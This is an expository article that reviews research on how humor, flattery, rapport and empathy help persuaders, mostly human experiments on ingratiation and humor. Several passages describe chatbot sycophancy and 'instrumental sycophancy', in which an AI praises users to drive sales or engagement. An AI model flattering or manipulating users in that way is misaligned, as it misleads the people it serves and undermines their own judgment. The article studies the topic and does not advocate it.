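# How likeability helps a persuader: humor, empathy, respect and flattery, in people and in AI systems

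## How being liked could help a persuader

Persuasion is the attempt to change what other people think or do by communicating with them, without force. Since Aristotle, writers have distinguished the argument from the person who makes it, and psychologists have run experiments on both since at least the 1950s. Much of the newest research concerns AI chatbots, which converse in writing and can be polite, funny or flattering to many people at once. Both lines of research address the old question of whether being liked helps a persuader, and if so, how.

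A woman who has installed a heat pump wants the man next door to replace his gas boiler with one. She could simply tell him the running costs, the size of the subsidy and the name of a good installer. Or she could give him the same facts in a friendlier way, by asking how his boiler got through the winter, laughing about the week she wore a coat indoors because she had misread the controls, admitting that the price put her off too, and telling him that anyone who keeps a garden like his will manage a thermostat. The two approaches differ in manner, which is how a persuader treats the target (the person whose mind or behavior she hopes to change), as distinct from the facts and arguments she offers.

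### Four routes from manner to influence

If the friendly version works better, one reason could be that a man who enjoys the conversation stays to hear her talk about the subsidy instead of going indoors after the first sentence.

He may also raise fewer silent objections while he listens. Psychologists call this silent objecting counterarguing, and a neighbor who seemed to look down on him would give him more reason to do it. Or he may trust her more, and take her word for the running costs when he would have checked a stranger's claims. Or he may want to please her or repay her kindness. He might then book the installer's visit because refusing would feel rude, while still thinking that heat pumps are a fad.

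That last possibility is why attitude change (what the target thinks) should be distinguished from compliance (what the target does). The psychologist Robert Cialdini listed liking and reciprocation, the impulse to return favors, among six general principles of influence. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on persuasion by and of AI systems, describes Cialdini's liking principle as a preference for complying with people we find attractive or similar to ourselves. Both principles can work without the target believing anything new.

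Trust raises a different problem. If receptiveness means being ready to hear a message out and weigh it, the man becomes more receptive when he stays longer and objects less. But if he trusts his neighbor completely, he may not weigh her figures at all.

The routes can be compared by where in the persuasion process each would act. William McGuire described persuasion in 1969 as a series of steps, which *The Development of the Hierarchy of Effects*, a history of such schemes in advertising, lists as presentation (meeting the message), attention, comprehension, yielding (accepting the message), retention and behavior (acting on it). Each step depends on the ones before, so losses compound. If four in five people got through each of the six steps, about 26 in 100 would reach the end (0.8 to the sixth power).

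| Route | Steps it mainly affects | What an experimenter would have to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More time | Exposure and attention, and through them understanding | How long people stay when they are free to leave |
| Less counterarguing | Acceptance | The objections people write down afterwards |
| More trust | Acceptance | Ratings of honesty and expertise; whether thin arguments do as well as full ones |
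| Wish to please or repay | Behavior | The gap between what people do for the persuader and what they think in private |

People can skip some of these steps. The man who books the visit to be polite acts without accepting anything, and the man who takes his neighbor's word accepts her conclusion without following her reasons. Two theories from around 1980 deal with the second case.

### Thinking hard and thinking little

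By the 1970s, persuasion research had produced conflicting results. Petty and Cacioppo (1986) write in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* that nearly every factor studied had increased persuasion in some situations, had no effect in others and reduced it in still others. Even an expert source sometimes made a message less persuasive. They explained these results by differences in how much people think about a message. They call careful thought about the arguments "elaboration", and it depends on a person having both the motivation and the ability to do it. In their example of a proposal to reform taxes, one citizen goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and reworks last year's return, while another backs the plan because the Secretary of the Treasury seems credible.

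The first citizen takes what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route, and the second takes the peripheral route, on which a person relies on a simple cue. An attractive source is one of their standard examples of a cue. They therefore predict that likeability will matter most when the target is thinking little, and less as scrutiny increases. They also predict that opinions formed from cues will be shorter-lived, easier to reverse and less likely to guide behavior.

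The model is more flexible than this summary suggests, because Petty and Cacioppo let a single factor affect persuasion in several ways. The neighbor's charm could be a cue, make the man think harder about what she says, or bias his thoughts in her favor. Her good humor after a winter with the heat pump could even be an argument, since it is some evidence that the pump is tolerable to live with. This flexibility is sensible, but it means that almost any result from an experiment on likeability will fit the model unless the experimenter also finds out what people were thinking.

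Chaiken (1980) proposed a closely related theory in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*. It distinguishes systematic processing, in which people work through the arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they apply a rule of thumb such as "people generally agree with people they like". Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) describe heuristic processing as relatively automatic, because it can happen even when people have neither the wish nor the capacity to think a topic through. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) favored a single route over two, but still credited both models with explaining why a factor such as expertise has different effects in different circumstances.

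Chaiken tested the idea with something close to flattery. Students at the University of Massachusetts read what they believed was an interview with a university administrator. In one version he called undergraduates responsible and mature, and in the other he called them irresponsible and immature. He then gave either two or six arguments for one of two unpopular positions: that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night, or that the university should switch to a trimester system. Some students expected to discuss that topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to think about it, while the others expected to discuss a different one.

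Students who did not expect the discussion moved 2.59 points on a 15-point scale toward the administrator who had praised them, and 1.18 points toward the one who had insulted them. Students who expected the discussion moved 2.48 and 1.88 points respectively, a gap that chance could easily produce. They responded instead to the number of arguments, moving about 3 points when given six and about 1.3 when given two.

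The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence for it is weak. The direct test of whether likeability mattered more to one group than to the other gave p = .25, far above the conventional .05 threshold. Among students who expected the discussion but read only two arguments, the likable administrator produced 2.20 points of change and the unlikable one 0.48, which does not fit the pattern. The groups were small, with 20 to 26 students each, so this result may be noise. It may also be that people who want to think fall back on liking when they have little to think about.

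A second experiment, with 80 students in Toronto, gave firmer support. An administrator either praised the university and the city and then gave one argument for trimesters, or criticized both and gave five. When the change was set for 1985, the flattering administrator with one argument did better, by 4.68 points to 2.18. When it was set for 1981, the rude administrator with five arguments did slightly better, by 3.73 to 2.78, but the difference was not significant. This time, the difference between the 1985 and 1981 groups was statistically significant. However, because the flattering administrator always gave one argument and the rude one always gave five, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of charm.

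In Chaiken's Massachusetts experiment, students rated the likable administrator as more expert, more trustworthy, more sincere and less biased, although the only sign he had given of any of these qualities was a good opinion of students. Among students with no stake in the topic, opinion change correlated with how expert they thought he was (.29) and only weakly with how many critical thoughts they had about his message (−.16). Among those with a stake, the correlation with critical thoughts was stronger (−.32). These results suggest that when people were not thinking much, likeability persuaded them more by building trust than by reducing counterarguments. They do not prove it, because students rated the administrator after giving their opinions, and someone who has just agreed with a speaker has a reason to find him knowledgeable.

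Praise did not always make a speaker more credible, either. The Toronto students found the flattering administrator warmer and friendlier than the rude one but less sincere, perhaps because of the praise or perhaps because he had so little to say.

About ten days after the Massachusetts session, a caller who claimed to be running a campus survey asked the students for their opinions again. The opinions of students who had expected the discussion had barely changed since the session. Among students without a stake who had read the likable administrator's message, the average opinion change had fallen from 2.59 points to 1.65, a loss of more than a third.

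### The people who walk away

Both theories start with someone who already has the message in front of them. Outside the laboratory most people can leave, and a persuader has no effect on those who do. A simple formula takes this into account:

average influence = share of people who listen × average change among those who listen

Here is an example with invented numbers, which assumes that people who don't listen to a message aren't changed by it. Of the people who come across a blunt message about heat pumps, 5% listen, and their support rises by 10 points on a 100-point scale. The average effect across everyone who comes across it is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points. A friendlier message replaces some of the facts with jokes and courtesies. It raises its listeners' support by only 8 points, but 20% of people listen, so its average effect is larger, at 0.20 × 8 = 1.6 points.

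The friendly message produces 0.8 times as much change per listener but has four times as many listeners, so its total effect is 3.2 times as large (4 × 0.8 = 3.2). With that many listeners, it would keep its advantage as long as the change per listener stayed above 2.5 points.

The average could drop from 10 points to 8 even if friendliness didn't weaken the argument for anyone, because the two averages come from different groups of people. If the original 5% still moved 10 points and the extra 15% moved about 7.3 points on average, the overall average would be 8. People who stay only because the speaker is pleasant may well be harder to convince.

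Suppose a researcher compares the two messages in the usual way, by paying people to read to the end. The share who finish is then close to 100% for both messages. If paid readers respond as willing ones do, the blunt message produces 10 points of change and the friendly one 8, so the researcher reports that friendliness slightly hurts. That would be correct for people who read the whole message, but it wouldn't show which message to use when people aren't paid to read. Even the measured change is a little off, because the paid group includes people who would otherwise have stopped reading.

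*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) applies the same division, into exposure to a message and acceptance given exposure, to political persuasion. In two survey experiments that forced exposure, chatbots persuaded about as well as established human methods. The paper also simulates real-world use and concludes that the difficulty of getting people into such conversations may have been what limited the chatbots' effect at the time. The experiments covered two models and a single conversation per person, so they could not measure any influence that builds as users grow attached to a chatbot, which the paper predicts.

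Finding out whether likeability increases the share of people who listen requires experiments in which people can leave. Chaiken secretly timed her students' reading. They read for longer when there were more arguments and when they expected to discuss the topic, and she lists no effect of the administrator's likeability. But the students were earning course credit and the transcript was short, so few had any reason to stop early.

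### Rational persuasion, manipulation and flattery

A persuader's manner can be effective and still be unfair to the target. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, try to say when. Most of the group worked at Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory, and they sorted the ways in which a text-generating AI system can persuade into six mechanisms. One is "trust and rapport", rapport being a shared sense of ease and goodwill between two parties. Under it they list six features:

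- politeness
- appeals to shared interests or similarity
- mirroring of the user's emotions and behavior
- praise and flattery
- sycophancy and agreeableness
- relational statements, such as simulated empathy, claims to resemble the user, or expressions of emotional dependence

The list does not include humor. It comes from a literature review and workshops with academics, so it covers factors that might matter but gives no estimates of how much. El-Sayed and colleagues call for more research on praise and shared interests.

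They divide persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion offers people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves. Rational persuasion can still cause harm. For example, someone persuaded by good advice to cook a child a nutritious meal may not know that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Manipulation, in their view, is wrong because of the process it uses, whatever the result.

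This definition raises a difficulty when it is combined with the two-path theories. If liking a speaker is a mental shortcut, every likable persuader benefits from one, and it would be absurd to call them all manipulators. The last part of the definition, whether the manner damages the target's own judgment, therefore has to separate manipulators from the rest. One reasonable test is whether the manner brings him to the evidence or takes the evidence's place. The neighbor's story about the coat keeps the man at the fence long enough to hear the prices, and he can make of them what he likes. But if the installer paid her for every referral, and she brought up his garden whenever he started to ask about noise, her compliments would be taking the place of evidence. They might be the same compliments, word for word, so nobody could tell the two cases apart from a list of the things she said.

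El-Sayed and colleagues accept that the line is "hard to sustain in practice", and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise but also shames a client about their body. They rate the risk of harm from trust and rapport as intermediate, lower than from deception and openly manipulative strategies but higher than from personalization, because rapport makes people more open to both good arguments and manipulation. They also hold that AI systems have no feelings and form no bonds, so a display of affection from one always risks deceiving the user. The woman who says that the price put her off too is reporting something that happened, but a chatbot that wrote the same sentence would be making it up.

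Flattery is praise given for its effect on the hearer, not because the hearer deserves it. It need not be false. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, point out that a flatterer can use only partial truths, exaggerating merits and leaving out faults. They also contrast flattery with empathy, which aims at understanding the other person. Sycophancy can sound like empathy because it echoes the same feelings, but it aims to please. Older research on ingratiation covers a related kind of behavior, designed to win a particular person's liking, usually for gain.

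In AI research, sycophancy has the narrower meaning of a system's tendency to agree with, praise or side with the user more than the facts support. Du and colleagues stress that this differs greatly from human sycophancy. An employee who flatters a manager has a purpose, picks the moment and may steer the conversation toward a topic that invites a compliment. A chatbot mostly endorses views the user has already stated, because of a tendency it acquired in training.

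That description fits a chatbot whose only task is to answer. It fits less well when a company instructs the chatbot to sell a subscription, or rewards it in training for keeping people online. Agreement and praise can then serve a further goal, such as a purchase, a longer session or a change of opinion. This is called instrumental sycophancy. The term applies even if the system has no intentions of its own, because the goal may be entirely the company's. One conversation can't show whether praise is instrumental. If a chatbot tells a user that a mediocre poem is wonderful and then mentions the paid version, the praise may be a sales technique, or it may be what the chatbot writes about every poem. A researcher can test this by removing the sales instruction and checking whether the praise drops.

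Habitual sycophancy involves agreeing with whatever the user already believes, so it is likely to make people surer of those views. A persuader using instrumental sycophancy can instead flatter someone about one thing to move them toward a new position on another.

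## Flattery from a shop and from a computer

Psychologists studied flattery as a means to an end decades before chatbots existed. Edward E. Jones, an American social psychologist, published the founding book on the subject, *Ingratiation*, in 1964. Hamilton (1983) recounts in *Observers' Perceptions of Ingratiation Strategies and Context* that Jones described ingratiation as "illicitly designed", since its real aim differs from its stated one. An ingratiator might praise the target, agree with the target's opinions, do favors, or pose as the kind of person the target admires.

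### The flatterer's dilemma

An employee has the most to gain from flattering the manager who decides on her promotion. But Vonk writes in the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* that observers easily recognize flattery of a superior, because the flatterer's dependence alerts them to a possible ulterior motive. Jones also warned, in a passage that Hamilton quotes, that the transparent flatterer "loses ground and suffers from the attempt".

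Higher stakes don't help the flatterer. Suppose, hypothetically, that praise raises the manager's opinion of the employee by 2 points if it seems sincere and lowers it by 4 if the manager sees through it. Flattery then helps on average only if the chance of detection is below one in three, since (2/3 × 2) − (1/3 × 4) = 0. A coming promotion makes each point of the manager's opinion matter more, but it increases the possible gain and loss in the same proportion, so the break-even chance stays at one in three. The actual chance of detection, however, goes up.

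Jones thought a skilled flatterer could lower that chance. One method is to disagree sometimes on small matters, so that agreement on large ones looks like a considered judgment. Another is to acknowledge a weakness the target already knows they have, then praise a quality they hope to have but are unsure of.

The target may make the flatterer's task even easier. In 1967 Jones and three colleagues found that bystanders were better than targets at noticing insincerity. Vonk explains that the flatterer wants something, the target enjoys the praise, and neither has much reason to examine what is going on. Jones called this the "autistic conspiracy", using "autistic" in an older sense to describe thinking governed by wishes. But these early experiments tested only a mild form of the dilemma. Hamilton complains that the flatterers typically stood to gain only one to three dollars or a little course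 credit.

### What 69 studies found

Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, combined the results of earlier studies. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people rated the ingratiator's performance, and a significantly larger one on how much they liked the ingratiator. *Political Skills which Increase Income*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists Gordon's averages for each tactic across 69 studies as values of Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

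| Tactic | Average effect (d) |
| --- | --- |
| Praising the target | 0.31 |
| Agreeing with the target's opinions | 0.23 |
| Presenting oneself favorably | 0.15 |
| Several tactics, or a free choice of tactic | 0.10 |
| Doing favors | 0.05 |

A d of 0.31 is fairly small. The average person who received praise rated the ingratiator higher than about 62% of the people who received none did. The figure for self-presentation combines very different behaviors, including modesty, which had an effect of 0.77, and self-promotion, which slightly backfired, at −0.17. The woman with the heat pump may therefore gain more from her story about the coat than from her compliment about the garden.

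The gap between liking and performance ratings matters for persuasion because people can enjoy someone's company without thinking that person knows anything. An experiment at Princeton by Godfrey, Jones and Lord (1986) measured likeability and perceived competence separately. Fifty pairs of unacquainted students talked for 20 minutes, and again a week later. Before the second conversation, the experimenters told one member of each pair either to make the other like them or to seem highly competent. Those who tried to be liked rose from 6.55 to 7.35 on a 10-point scale of likeability, while their competence ratings barely changed (5.85 to 5.80). Those who tried to seem competent were rated only slightly more competent than before (5.05 to 5.25) and less likeable (5.85 to 5.15).

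Gordon also found that the effect of ingratiation depended on whether the person judging it was its target or an observer. Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023), in *Too Naïve to Lead*, attribute the difference to what each gets from the praise. Targets already tend to think well of themselves, so a compliment sounds accurate to them, and they feel they owe something in return. Observers don't get the pleasure of being praised, and they pay attention to the motive.

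Observers also judge the person being flattered. In 13 studies with 4,612 people, Rogers and colleagues examined what people think of a leader who does a favor for a flatterer. Observers often decided that the leader had naively believed the flattery, rated the leader as less competent, and thought the organization less fair. They assumed that a shrewd leader would have been as skeptical as they were. The favor helped only leaders whom the observers did not know well, by making them seem warmer. Du and colleagues note that a chatbot's flattery usually happens with nobody else watching, so it rarely gets this kind of scrutiny.

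Ingratiation also did worse in field studies than in the laboratory, and its average effect in Gordon's field studies was negative, according to the LessWrong post. One reader suggested that flattery works only at first, on strangers, and that colleagues catch on. The post's author replied that the difference between laboratory and field disappears in Gordon's data after adjusting for how obvious the ingratiation was. Both explanations could be right, since people who work together every day have more chances to notice flattery.

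Other field evidence is more favorable. Higgins, Judge and Ferris pooled 23 studies of influence tactics in 2003 and found that ingratiation had a correlation of .23 with success at work, nearly as high as that of rational argument (.26). That correlation doesn't establish that flattery caused the success, because employees may find it easier to be pleasant to a boss who already favors them. A restaurant experiment by John Seiter avoids this problem. Waitresses in northern Utah complimented some of 94 pairs of diners on their choice of dish and didn't compliment the others. The complimented diners tipped about 19% of the bill, compared with 16% for the others, even though waitresses openly depend on diners for tips. Perhaps the diners didn't notice the motive, or noticed it and tipped more anyway out of politeness.

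### Praise from a department store

In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, marketing researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested flattery with an obvious motive. Their leaflet for an invented department store described the store and praised the reader's sense of fashion. A store sending such a leaflet would want to sell clothes and could not know how each reader dressed. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, participants overwhelmingly classed the leaflet as flattery with an ulterior motive.

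Chan and Sengupta suspected that people react to such praise in two stages. First, they automatically feel a little pleasure, which makes them like the store more. Then they remember who is praising them and why, and judge the store less favorably. This second stage takes time and effort. If it doesn't erase the first reaction, people end up with both an automatic attitude and a considered one, which psychologists call implicit and explicit attitudes.

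To separate them, the researchers gave some participants only five seconds to answer each question about the leaflet and the store, and let others take as long as they liked. The hurried group rated both the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favorably, according to a summary of the work (HKUST, 2010). One of the studies had 55 students, according to *The Business of Emotion*, a later HKUST article on Sengupta's research.

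In the second experiment, participants read the flattering leaflet and chose between a coupon for that store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no praise. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who came back and chose three days later. Chan and Sengupta's explanation is that the correction had faded by then but the first pleasant reaction had not.

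The 26-percentage-point gap is large, but experiments of this kind measure gaps imprecisely. With 30 people in each group, for instance, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3 to 49 points. The outcome also required little commitment, because taking a coupon costs nothing. According to HKUST's article, flattered people were more likely to "actually purchase from the store", but the store did not exist.

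The change went in the opposite direction from the one in Chaiken's Massachusetts experiment, where the effect of a likable speaker shrank with time. The two results are compatible. Chaiken measured opinions for which the speaker's charm gave no reasons, so little held a new opinion in place. Chan and Sengupta measured a preference for the flatterer itself and began with people who were actively discounting the praise, so forgetting could only help the store.

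A third experiment tested whether the automatic attitude would last after participants learned of the store's drawbacks, such as high prices and a narrow range of clothes. Their considered opinion of the store fell, but their automatic one did not.

The results so far could also mean that people in a hurry rate everything generously. The researchers' work on self-esteem is evidence against this. Some participants wrote about a trait they valued in themselves before they saw the leaflet. When rushed, they rated the store lower than equally rushed people who had not done the exercise. Others wrote about something they wanted to change in themselves, and the flattery worked better on them. The praise apparently appealed to people's wish to feel good about themselves, which they can satisfy in other ways. Writing about a valued trait might therefore protect shoppers from flattery, though few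 will do it before opening their mail.

In later work, Chan and Sengupta had participants read a salesperson's sincere-sounding compliments to another customer and then give their own reactions. Participants envied the other customer and disliked both that customer and the salesperson. But they were also more willing to buy something expensive, apparently to feel less envious. This is a good reason not to treat liking and willingness to buy as measures of each other.

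### Praise from a computer

The human author of a leaflet might have meant its flattery. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested flattery from a computer, which could not have meant it. At Stanford, 41 people partnered with a computer in a guessing game. One group received praise from the computer and believed that it reflected how well they were doing. Another group received praise after the experimenters had told them that it had nothing to do with their performance. The third group received neutral feedback.

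The players who knew the praise was meaningless still enjoyed themselves more than the neutral group. They thought they had done better, and they had a higher opinion of the computer. Their responses were similar to those of players who believed the praise.

Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from a computer has much the same effects as flattery from a person. However, the similar results for their flattered and sincerely praised groups are only weak evidence that flattery works as well as sincere praise. With about 14 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is larger than one standard deviation, more than three times Gordon's average effect for flattery, so theirs could easily have missed an advantage for sincere praise. A 2023 experiment, *Sincere praise and flattery*, did find one, using animated faces that gave people sincere praise,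 flattery or neither. Participants were happiest with sincere praise and most liked the faces that gave it, but they preferred flattery to no praise. The more a person generally sought praise, the less their liking for a face depended on whether its praise was sincere.

The Stanford experiment belonged to a larger research program. Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, drew on 35 studies to argue that people respond to computers, television and other media much as they respond to real people and places. Applied to computers, the idea is called "computers are social actors". Its supporters think that users apply social rules out of habit, without asking whether the rules make sense, and not because they mistake the machine for a person.

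Flattery is an awkward test of this idea. Fogg and Nass had no human flatterer in their experiment, so they could compare the computer with people only through earlier research. Chan and Sengupta's leaflet had a similar effect, even though a leaflet is not a social actor. People may enjoy praise from any source and think better of whatever is in front of them when they receive it.

A companion experiment on favors supports the theory better. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (1997), Fogg and Nass had people work with either a computer that had already helped them or a different one. People gave more help to the computer that had helped them, working longer and doing better work. There were also signs of retaliation. A good mood alone would not explain why people treated one computer differently from another. This is also one of the few results in this literature that concern time, although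 the extra effort followed useful help rather than flattery.

Later tests gave mixed results. *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson*, a study of praise from simulated onlookers, describes two of them. Johnson and Gardner found that people reacted to a computer's flattery as they would to a person's, but only if they had a lot of experience with computers. One would expect the reverse if the effect came from naivety about machines. Eun-Ju Lee had people play a trivia game with a computer that they knew might give wrong answers. Those it praised had a better overall impression of it and rated its performance higher.

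Shechtman and Horowitz challenged the broader theory in *Media Inequality in Conversation*. Their participants all held a structured text conversation with a computer program, but some believed that a person was typing the replies. Those participants did much more to build a relationship with their partner. People may therefore apply some social rules to a machine but hold back most of what they would offer a person. All these experiments used programs far less fluent than current chatbots, so the results are a poor guide to how large the difference is today.

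### A politician who praises the audience

Liking a computer, enjoying a game and taking a coupon are all different from accepting an argument. The flattering store's leaflet contained very little argument, so a shopper could prefer that store without having been persuaded by one. Cavazza and Guidetti (2018) came closer to studying persuasion in *Captatio Benevolentiae*, where they added flattery to a political speech. The title is the Latin name for the old rhetorical device of winning an audience's goodwill at the start.

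In their first experiment, 63 Italian students read about 250 words of a speech by Paolo Alberti, an invented candidate for student representative on their university's administrative board. In one version, he addressed students of the reader's own department and said he had "always valued the students of this department". In another, he gave the same compliment to philosophy students, none of whom took part in the experiment. The third version had no compliment. On a 7-point scale, students rated him 5.31 when he praised their own department, 4.98 when he praised the philosophy students and 4.61 when he praised nobody. Only the difference between 5.31 and 4.61 was statistically significant.

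In the second experiment, a candidate for national office spoke either to university students or to farmers. Half the participants, all of them students, read a version in which he called his listeners creative, intelligent and a resource for the country. Cavazza and Guidetti dropped 41 of the 175 participants because they could not remember which audience he addressed. Among the other 134, the compliment raised his rating from 4.15 to 4.43. This increase is about a third of a standard deviation, close to Gordon's average for flattery and less than half the effect of praising the reader's own department in the first experiment.

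Students also liked the candidate better when he praised farmers, by about as much as when he praised students. The compliment didn't make them more suspicious of him, even though politicians are known to depend on voters. This seems to conflict with the research on bystanders, but those bystanders were often watching someone gain an advantage, while students lose nothing when a politician praises farmers. Cavazza and Guidetti think that observers concluded that a man who speaks kindly of others is kind. They concede that people might judge him less generously if they knew his party or had heard him praise a different audience the day before.

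The rating combined how readers judged the candidate on six adjectives, such as "skilled", "sincere" and "dishonest", with their intention to vote for him. Candidates give speeches to win votes, so the rating captures a kind of persuasion. But neither experiment measured whether readers agreed with his proposals.

The only sign that flattery made people more receptive to the speech itself was that they remembered it better. In the first experiment, students who read either compliment correctly answered about 3.4 of 4 true-or-false questions about the speech, compared with 2.7 among those who read no compliment. None of the questions concerned the flattery, so the compliment may have made readers pay more attention to the rest. It did not lead them to write down more thoughts about the speech, though 19 of the 63 skipped that task. The second experiment had no memory test. Cavazza and Guidetti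 instead timed how long people took to complete the questionnaire, as a rough measure of how hard they were thinking. People took just under six minutes on average, and the compliment made no significant difference.

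## Jokes in persuasive messages

Speakers often open with a joke to win goodwill before they start to argue, which is also why Paolo Alberti, the invented student candidate, complimented his audience. But a joke, unlike a compliment, can lead the audience to decide that the speaker didn't mean any of the message, even if it gets a laugh.

### "Only a joke"

The communication researchers Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne studied this risk in *All Joking Aside* (2007). They used comedians' monologues that made a serious point about a social issue, and compared students' responses to comic and serious messages. They looked at how much the students liked the source, how closely they attended to the message, how much they silently argued with it, and whether they dismissed it as a joke. They measured the students' opinions straight away and again about a week later.

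Students who found a message funny liked the comedian more, paid closer attention and thought of fewer counterarguments, all of which should help a persuader. But they were also more likely to treat the message as irrelevant to what they should think, which researchers call message discounting.

A listener can discount a joke's message without misunderstanding it. Suppose a comedian jokes that her city has spent more on a statue of a cyclist than on cycle lanes. A listener can understand the point, remember it and repeat it to friends, yet never treat it as a reason to vote for a different mayor. The two-path theories don't clearly account for him, since he thinks about the message with some care and then disregards its conclusion.

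He also shows why a lack of objections can mislead an experimenter. People have little reason to argue with something they don't take seriously. If a funny message draws fewer objections than a serious one, the joke may have lowered the audience's resistance, or the audience may have stopped treating the message as an argument. An experimenter who counts objections therefore also has to ask whether people discounted the message.

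Nabi and her colleagues expected that discounting might wear off, producing a sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive with time. Carl Hovland and his colleagues described this effect in the 1940s, after finding that a US Army propaganda film had changed some of soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. The usual explanation is that people at first discount a message because of some cue, such as a biased source, and later forget the cue but remember the message.

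A humorous message can become more persuasive over time only if the thought that it was just a joke fades faster than the argument does. In an invented example, a monologue's argument would move listeners by 6 points, but the thought that it was just a joke takes away 5, for a net effect of 1. A week later, people have forgotten some of the argument, so it is worth 4 points, but the thought that it was a joke takes away only 1. The net effect has grown from 1 point to 3 without listeners hearing anything new. If both had faded at the same rate, the net effect would have shrunk.

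The delayed measurement gave some evidence of this pattern. The comic material had no clear advantage at first, but its influence grew over the following week. The imaginary department store in Chan and Sengupta's study similarly gained favor when shoppers had three days to forget why they distrusted its leaflet.

### What 89 studies found

*A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar* (Walter, Cody and colleagues, 2018) combined 89 studies of humor and persuasion from several fields. Its results are correlations (r), which the last column converts to Cohen's d for comparison with Gordon's figures for ingratiation. The conversion assumes that equal numbers of people received messages with and without humor.

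| Outcome | r | Approximate d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion overall | .13 | 0.26 |
| Knowledge | .23 | 0.47 |
| Attitudes | .12 | 0.24 |
| Intention to act | .09 | 0.18 |

Humor has a small overall effect on persuasion. The average person who received a humorous message was more persuaded than about 60% of those who received one without humor. That is about typical for choices about how to word a message, most of which have small effects. The median correlation was .11 across 206 effects that other researchers collected from meta-analyses of persuasion.

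Humor had its largest effect on what people learned and its smallest on what they planned to do. McGuire's steps would predict this, because a joke that gets people's attention can directly help them learn, while their intentions also depend on the later steps. Flattery also helped Cavazza and Guidetti's students remember a speech.

Walter and colleagues also tested for the sleeper effect across studies and did not find it. This is stronger evidence than the positive result from a single research team, though it doesn't entirely rule out the effect for comedians. A sleeper effect needs both a strong message and a strong reason to dismiss it, and many humorous messages provide only one of these. For example, viewers of a funny car insurance advertisement know that the company wants to sell insurance, so there may be little discounting to wear off. Still, a campaigner would be unwise to expect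 a joke that fails at first to become persuasive later.

Persuasion also depended on the amount of humor, following an inverted U. It rose as messages became funnier, then fell as they became funnier still. Discounting could explain the fall, since the more a message resembles a comedy routine, the easier it is to dismiss as a joke. The meta-analysis doesn't prove this, because very funny messages may differ from mildly funny ones in other ways, such as how much room they leave for facts.

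Relevance mattered most for people who cared about the topic. Humor related to the message worked better on them, presumably because it kept them thinking about the subject. The neighbor's story about wearing a coat indoors is related humor because it's about a heat pump, and it includes a useful warning about the controls. A joke about a parrot might get a bigger laugh from the man next door, but if his boiler is failing and he wants to know what to buy, it would only delay the answer.

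### Funny advertisements

Advertising researchers have studied humor in persuasion more than anyone else. A meta-analysis of 369 correlations from their work found that humor made people pay more attention to an advertisement, enjoy it more and feel better. It also improved their opinion of the brand and made them more willing to buy. But humor improved opinions of the advertisement about twice as much as opinions of the brand, and it made the source less credible.

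These results only partly fit Nabi's account. Humor increased attention, as it did with the comedians. But the pooled advertising studies gave no evidence that humor changed people's positive or negative thoughts, as it should if it reduces counterarguing, or that it made them like the advertiser more. One reason may be that a comedian gets the credit for telling her own jokes, whereas viewers of an insurance company's funny commercial may credit the actors or the scriptwriter.

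Humor also differs from the trust route because it lowered credibility in advertising. Students in Chaiken's study, by contrast, thought that the administrator who praised them was more expert. The loss of credibility should matter little for soft drinks, where a buyer needs hardly any information, but a good deal for heat pumps, where a buyer has to believe someone's figures for the running costs.

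The advertising results also differ from those of Walter and colleagues on how much humor is best. In the advertising studies, opinions of the brand improved in a straight line as advertisements got funnier. The kind of message may explain the difference. More humor strengthens an advertisement that works mainly by attaching a pleasant feeling to a brand, but too many jokes can crowd out the argument in a message that relies on one.

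In *The Effects of Humor in the Media*, Miczo and Zhao reviewed 47 published articles on media experiments and concluded that most compared a piece of funny content with a piece of unfunny content, instead of varying the humor within one message. A comic monologue and a news report on the same issue also differ in length, vocabulary, and number of facts, and any of these could change how persuasive they are. A more careful experimenter would add jokes to some copies of a message and leave the rest of the text unchanged.

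### When a joke costs the persuader

Some of the best-known advertisers of the last century thought jokes were a waste of money. In *The Use and Effect of Humor in Different Advertising Media*, Weinberger, Spotts and colleagues recount that Claude Hopkins (1923) and Rosser Reeves (1960) advised against trying to amuse customers at all. Hopkins and Reeves reasoned that nobody buys from a clown and that humor draws attention away from the message.

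The first of these worries has some support, since funny advertisements are seen as less credible. The second applies to some jokes but not on average, since people learn more from humorous messages overall. Still, a joke can draw attention to an advertisement without drawing attention to its message. If viewers can retell the joke but can't name the product, the joke has distracted them from the message. A joke that depends on the product's selling point avoids this problem, because nobody can retell it without mentioning the selling point.

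A joke can also put people off, even when they find it funny. In one experiment, people found a cola advertisement with toilet humor hilarious but also disgusting, and afterward they preferred tea, juice or water to cola. Hostile jokes carry a similar risk. Psychologists distinguish affiliative humor, which is friendly and builds goodwill, from aggressive humor, which includes sarcasm and put-downs. The neighbor can safely laugh at her own mistake with the thermostat, but laughing at the man for still burning gas would give him a reason to defend keeping his boiler.

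According to the University of Miami School of Communication's *Understanding the many uses of humor* (2026), Nicholas Carcioppolo and his colleagues combined a survey with an experiment to identify groups of people who are more or less open to persuasion by humorous messages. They concluded that whether such messages work depends on the audience. Jokes could therefore help persuade some people and put others off, even with an average effect of .13.

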